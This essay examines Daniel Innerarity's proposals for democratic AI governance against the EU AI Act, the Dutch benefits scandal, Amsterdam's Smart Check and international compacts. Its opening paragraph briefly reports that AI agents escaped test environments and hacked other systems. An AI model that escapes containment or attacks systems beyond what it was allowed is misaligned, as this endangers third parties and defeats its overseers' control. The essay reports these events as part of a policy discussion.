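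The AI Act's first big test may come soon. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, a check before release would come too late, because the harm happened during testing. Demos Helsinki's *Framework for democratic AI governance* (2026) makes a related case for safeguards over the entire life cycle, since otherwise companies with little accountability make the early design choices.

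The Act only partly provides for contestability, meaning that people can challenge an automated decision and have it reviewed. In a passage that Urteaga quotes, Innerarity calls for a new "architecture of justification and control" in which people can examine automated decisions and review them critically. The Act gives a person whom a high-risk system has seriously affected the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. They can also complain to a supervisor. But the Act gives them no right to a new decision. For that they have to use other routes, such as the data protection rules on fully automated decisions or an ordinary appeal in court. An appeal is far more useful to people who have been given an explanation, and many Dutch parents never learned why the authority suspected them. It's unclear how useful the right to an explanation is before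 December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until then.

A law also can't guarantee that a good explanation exists. In the interview with the UOC, Innerarity said that people could at least ask a bureaucrat for reasons, but would struggle to get them from a machine. He wants to distinguish between types of opacity and demand a suitable level of transparency for each. This is sensible, because a court can order a company to reveal what it keeps secret, but that won't remove the opacity that comes from a neural network's complexity.

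The AI Act does least about concentrated power. It regulates systems according to how risky they are, and hardly ever according to who owns them, so it barely constrains a search company that treats every website fairly but controls access to information. This is partly because other EU law addresses the problem. The Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data with competitors, so European law as a whole does more about concentrated power than the AI Act alone. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in an analysis of the final text, nevertheless see the AI Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms. If so, it is an indirect reaction, and it could even help the companies that worried its drafters, because documentation costs a large company proportionately less than a small one.

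The law can adapt better than its history suggests. The Commission can extend the list of high-risk uses and change the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations without a new law. The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply this month, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Innerarity asks for this kind of learning. The postponement is harder to judge. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, which is a fair reason for some delay, but people who apply for a job or a benefit in the meantime go without the protection.

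### Too weak or too burdensome?

On migration, Innerarity and colleagues report that Encarnación La Spina, another contributor to the 2024 issue, considers the AI Act insufficient to prevent discrimination at Europe's borders. Regí Rodríguez objects to the Act's whole method, arguing that AI affects the structure of public authority and that its regulation needs a constitutional basis as well as risk management. This is close to Innerarity's view that citizens must authorise the purposes of automated government.

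On the other side, Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular para innovar?*, says the EU has a zeal for regulation, though he notes that the Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has called for more agile rules and more money, according to a report by the Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), a Spanish socialist foundation. In *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA* (2026), Alameda Castillo reports that the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, says Europe doesn't want to fall behind in deploying AI, where it still trails the United States.

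The AI Act does not explain that gap well, because most of its high-risk duties have never applied. Companies may have held back because they expected these duties, but Europe also had less investment and fewer large technology companies long before 2021. Peña López (2025), in *Contracte social i IA*, blames the lack of investment. He calls the Act a fairly good law, but sees it as a defensive reaction in a battle that Europe is losing for now. Enrique Dans, a business professor, accepts in Invertia's *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial no solo regularla* (2025) that preventing risks is essential. He warns that without an economic vision Europe will depend on other people's models, but neither his argument nor Peña López's is a reason to repeal the Act.

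Innerarity's position is moderate. He writes in the UNESCO report that governance must respect the logic of technology without underestimating what democracies can do, and in the book that we should learn to use AI more carefully instead of slowing research down. *Neither fish nor fowl* (Bosoer, Cantero Gamito et al., 2022), a policy brief he co-wrote, calls it unwise to reject AI's political uses out of hand and proposes to democratise them. But he writes in the UNESCO report that public debate must include the possible need to stop or reject certain applications, so he seems to have no objection in principle to bans like those in the Act.

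Casanovas (2025), in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. That is often true, since hospitals are more likely to buy a diagnostic program that somebody has checked. But sometimes the choice is real. A ten-person company that sells recruitment software has to pay for the paperwork, while the benefit goes to job applicants, who aren't its customers. Lawmakers can decide that the benefit justifies the cost, but they should acknowledge the cost.

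One way to lower the cost is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests its system under supervision before selling it. The Act requires member states to set these up. Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, argues that a common European network of sandboxes would help supervisors learn without relaxing the rules. He works for Adigital, an industry association, so he has an interest in friendly supervision. But Innerarity also recommends sandboxes, as a way for public bodies and companies to share data. If supervisors publish what they find, companies that didn't take part can also learn from it.

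## Which institutions does he propose, within states and across borders?

Innerarity ends his UNESCO report with recommendations to member states, most only a sentence or two long. Taken together, they give elected bodies the job of setting the purposes of AI, and a wider group of supervisors and monitors the job of checking what the systems do.

| Who | What Innerarity wants them to do |
|---|---|
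| Parliamentary science and technology committees | Act as the main channel for dialogue with national and regional parliaments |
| Parliamentary committees for the future | Look ahead, so that AI laws don't go out of date too soon |
| Independent public supervisors | Oversee each phase of a technology, starting before anything goes wrong |
| Auditors | Examine algorithms so that people can understand and challenge decisions |
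| Civil society organisations | Monitor algorithms from outside government |
| Regions, cities, companies and citizens | Take part in decisions about AI |
| National governments | Fund an AI strategy, teach digital skills, require labels on AI-generated content and manage data as a public good |

Innerarity divides people into those who generate data, those who can store it and those who know how to get value from it. He thinks the last and smallest group makes the rules, so he would manage data more like a commons than private property. One of his suggestions is the "data lake", a large shared store that public bodies and companies can both use.

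This could work well for bus timetables but would be harder for benefit files, because they record people's debts and illnesses. In a heading in his book, Innerarity also calls privacy a public good, but the report has no rule for cases where the two goods conflict. Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied shared fisheries and pastures, found that lasting commons had clear membership, monitors and graduated penalties. Innerarity would still have to supply these for data.

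### Why algorithms belong in parliament

The parliamentary committees matter more to Innerarity than their brief mention suggests. He titled a 2023 essay *Un parlamento para los algoritmos* ("A parliament for algorithms"), and in chapter 13 of his book he asks how algorithms can be represented politically.

He sees the history of democracy as one of politicisation. People once took tradition, customs, the body and inequality as given, and later opened them to debate. He thinks technology should be next, but that it tends to escape debate. According to Urteaga, the chapter gives several reasons. Technology works through suggestion and people's habits instead of orders, so there is rarely an obvious moment to object. It looks neutral because it processes symbols without seeming to judge anyone. Its apparent sophistication also makes it seem too complex to regulate and too powerful to refuse.

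For example, a minister who proposed investigating one in ten benefit claimants would have to defend that number in parliament, but a programmer can set the same policy without anyone having to defend it, by choosing a threshold at which the software flags one in ten.

Although an expert agency could also find the threshold, Innerarity wants parliament involved because he regards politicisation as a guarantee of pluralism. A parliament contains an opposition with a reason to challenge the threshold. How this would work is less clear, as the part of his chapter on bringing digitalisation into parliament is only about three pages long. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, but it mostly debates long-term reports and doesn't normally handle bills. A similar committee could warn that an AI law was out of date, but other members would have to change it.

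Parliaments also make mistakes. Dutch politicians had demanded a harder line on fraud before the benefits scandal. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, later spent years getting the facts out of the government, and in 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed lawmakers as well as officials and judges. Parliamentary dispute eventually exposed the injustice, as Innerarity would hope, but too late for many families.

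### One benefit claim, from adoption to appeal

An example, not taken from Innerarity, shows how his institutions might fit together. Suppose a ministry wants software to select housing-benefit claims for investigation. It would first tell the science and technology committee what it was looking for and how many honest claimants it was willing to investigate. An independent supervisor would then test the software before launch. The committee shouldn't assume that a caseworker will catch any remaining mistakes, because, as Innerarity (2025) notes in *Governance of Algorithms*, standardised procedures were meant to minimise human intervention.

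A year later, auditors examine 10,000 claims. People born in the country made 8,000 of them, of which 200 contain errors. Migrants, who have more trouble with the forms, made the other 2,000, of which 200 also contain errors. In both groups the software finds 80% of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. Claimants who filled in the form correctly therefore run the same risk of being flagged wherever they were born. But the software flags 12.5% of migrants' claims overall and only 6.9% of the others.

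The auditors can calculate both comparisons, but nobody can make both equal while faulty claims are more common in one group. Equal overall rates would then require different error rates for migrants and non-migrants. In *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa*, Innerarity (2023) argues that this choice has to go back to politics, because people hold different conceptions of justice and no method of adding up their views can settle the matter. In his view, a society has to make political commitments through deliberation.

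Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, software meant to choose welfare applications for investigation. Tests showed a bias against migrants, and the city adjusted the training data to remove it. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the software instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. The tests protected people because the city had the power to stop the project. Innerarity doesn't specify whether his auditors would have that power or could only publish their findings.

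Civil society monitors could notice patterns that a claimant who sees only their own refusal can't. An organisation that collects 300 refusals, for example, may find that most involve the same badly translated question. It needs access to records to do this, but Innerarity doesn't explicitly propose giving it that access.

Suppose the software flags a woman who entered her annual income in the box for monthly income, and the ministry stops her payments. Innerarity wants her to be able to understand the decision and contest it. He leaves open who would hear her appeal, how soon, and whether she would be paid in the meantime, which may matter most if her rent is due.

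An appeal also depends on the rule the judge applies. Many Dutch parents did appeal, but until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming a whole childcare allowance over a small mistake. It would therefore help if the ministry had to report the results of appeals to the parliamentary committee, which could then reconsider the rule. Innerarity doesn't propose this, but it would fit his demand that everything in a democracy stay open to repoliticisation.

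His most specific proposals are the parliamentary committees, the labels and the checks before use. He asks for "adequate" budgets for national strategies but doesn't set aside any money for supervision, and he says little about penalties except that fines aren't enough. Some vagueness was unavoidable because he was writing for nearly every government in the world, and a supervisor that suits Denmark may be useless in a country where the president appoints every judge. But the powers he leaves unspecified are the ones a ministry would be most likely to resist.

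### Would more participation help?

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, would object to parts of this design. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also calls it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices its supporters want to correct. He would rather make the existing administration more democratic.

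Participation takes time that some people don't have. If the ministry held twenty evening meetings about its software, a retired engineer could attend them all, but a cleaner on housing benefit who works nights couldn't attend any, so the meetings might represent the public less well than a vote in parliament.

Himmelreich's objection hardly applies to the core of Innerarity's proposal, which relies on parliaments, public supervisors and appeals. Innerarity has also defended indirect democracy, with its regulators and courts, against the populist preference for plebiscites. The objection applies much more to Innerarity's call for regions, cities, companies and citizens to share in decisions. He doesn't explain who would choose the participants or whose view would prevail, and a company can pay someone to attend every meeting. A ministry that had to answer to every institution on his long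 list might also spend more time on reports than on fixing its software.

Amsterdam's experience partly supports both sides. An advisory council of about fifteen people, including welfare recipients, opposed Smart Check, which shows that participation can be inexpensive and perceptive. But the city went ahead and stopped only after its own tests went badly, which is closer to what Himmelreich recommends. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about democratisation and argue that eight seemingly plausible sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions.

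Himmelreich's remedy is also limited, because a more democratic ministry would use software better but couldn't decide how a company on another continent builds that software.

### Where does the demos end?

Innerarity wrote in a column for El País, *La decisión de Siri* (Innerarity, 2018), that the machinery of modern democracy dates from the age of nation states, hierarchical organisations and industrial economies, while digital technology is decentralised and not tied to a place. In the UNESCO report he concludes that democracies need a "giant leap in political innovation".

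The difficulty concerns the demos, the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. In his earlier work on Europe and on justice between generations, Innerarity argued that states' decisions affect people who can't vote there because they live elsewhere or haven't been born. In the UNESCO report, he writes that a genuine democracy gives citizens a say in the decisions that affect them. If democracy requires this, the demos can't simply end at a state's border.

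AI makes this more pressing. When a developer in California changes how its model processes documents, a benefits office in Bilbao that uses the model may reject different applicants the next day. People in Bilbao can't vote for the legislators who could regulate the developer. If a government lets a company train a model on citizens' records, the next generation may be unable to get the data back.

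The principle is hard to apply. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what gets decided, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. People who don't exist yet can't vote either. A weaker version, in which someone speaks for people abroad and future generations without voting on their behalf, seems more workable. The UNESCO report fits this version better because Innerarity wants global standards to reflect interests from around the world, especially those of marginalised regions. A committee for the future could speak for later generations, although he gives it only the smaller job of keeping AI laws up to date.

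### Are standards easier than a halt?

Innerarity calls for "universal standards", but to agree on them, states would have to overcome the same rivalry that, in his view, makes a binding worldwide halt unimaginable. He also writes that the Internet "is a global common good and should be governed as such".

Whether standards avoid the problem depends on what they require. Every country gains from using the same Internet protocols, and a country that invented its own would mainly cut itself off, so the standard needs little policing. A common format for reporting AI incidents might work in a similar way. With a halt, however, each country may do best if the others stop while it carries on. A rule requiring three months of safety tests before release would create the same temptation on a smaller scale, since a country that skipped the tests would gain three months on its rivals. Some of the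 standards Innerarity cares most about, such as independent checks before use, create this temptation too.

A jurisdiction with a large market can avoid the problem by imposing its rules on every company that sells there, and EU law often spreads this way. But people elsewhere then live under rules made by a parliament they can't elect, which was Innerarity's concern about the demos.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, is a partial precedent for governing the Internet as a common good. It has worked without US government oversight since 2016, but it only helps make sure that an address leads to the right place, whatever people publish there. Innerarity is also concerned with the quality of public debate online, on which governments disagree far more.

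### What states have accepted

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is good evidence that states can agree on a binding treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. As Presno Linera recounts in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Europa*, it invited eleven non-member states to negotiate, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, and let 68 representatives of civil society and industry take part as observers. But states first discussed the drafts in private, and critics alleged that the United States had refused to share some information with non-state participants. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the early signatories.

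States that ratify the convention must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people ways to challenge it. These duties would cover the case of the woman who lost her housing benefit. Each government has much more freedom to choose its own measures for companies that aren't acting for the state, and governments don't have to apply the convention to national security. A conference of the member states follows up on the convention but can't fine anyone. The duties are binding, but most are general and have wide exceptions. In a report for the Council's parliamentary assembly, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), Deborah Bergamini still finds that democratic regulation isn't keeping up with the technology.

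The G20 includes the main rivals in AI. At its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact and for auditable AI wherever life, security or public trust is at stake, the Deccan Herald reported. The United States had already rejected centralised international control. In September 2026, all the G20 countries signed *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with AI's promise for productivity and growth. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), they favoured existing regulators over new AI watchdogs but still disagreed about oversight and safety. Innerarity could accept relying on existing regulators, provided they were independent and had enough staff. But the compact is weak evidence that rivals would accept a burdensome standard.

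The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a more demanding agreement when the UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027. His office described the proposed "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. It would also promote beneficial uses and keep AI away from "bad actors". Burnham argues that elected governments should shape AI's future, a view very close to Innerarity's. Incident reports may be the easiest part to agree on, because every country benefits from a warning. Independent checks will probably be harder, since governments may fear that inspectors would reveal their companies' secrets to rivals.

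The compact is still only a proposal. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Innerarity asks states to legislate at home while they pursue global standards, and his argument about parliament is a good reason not to wait. MPs could debate and amend a bill, but they would receive a G20 agreement only after governments had settled the text.
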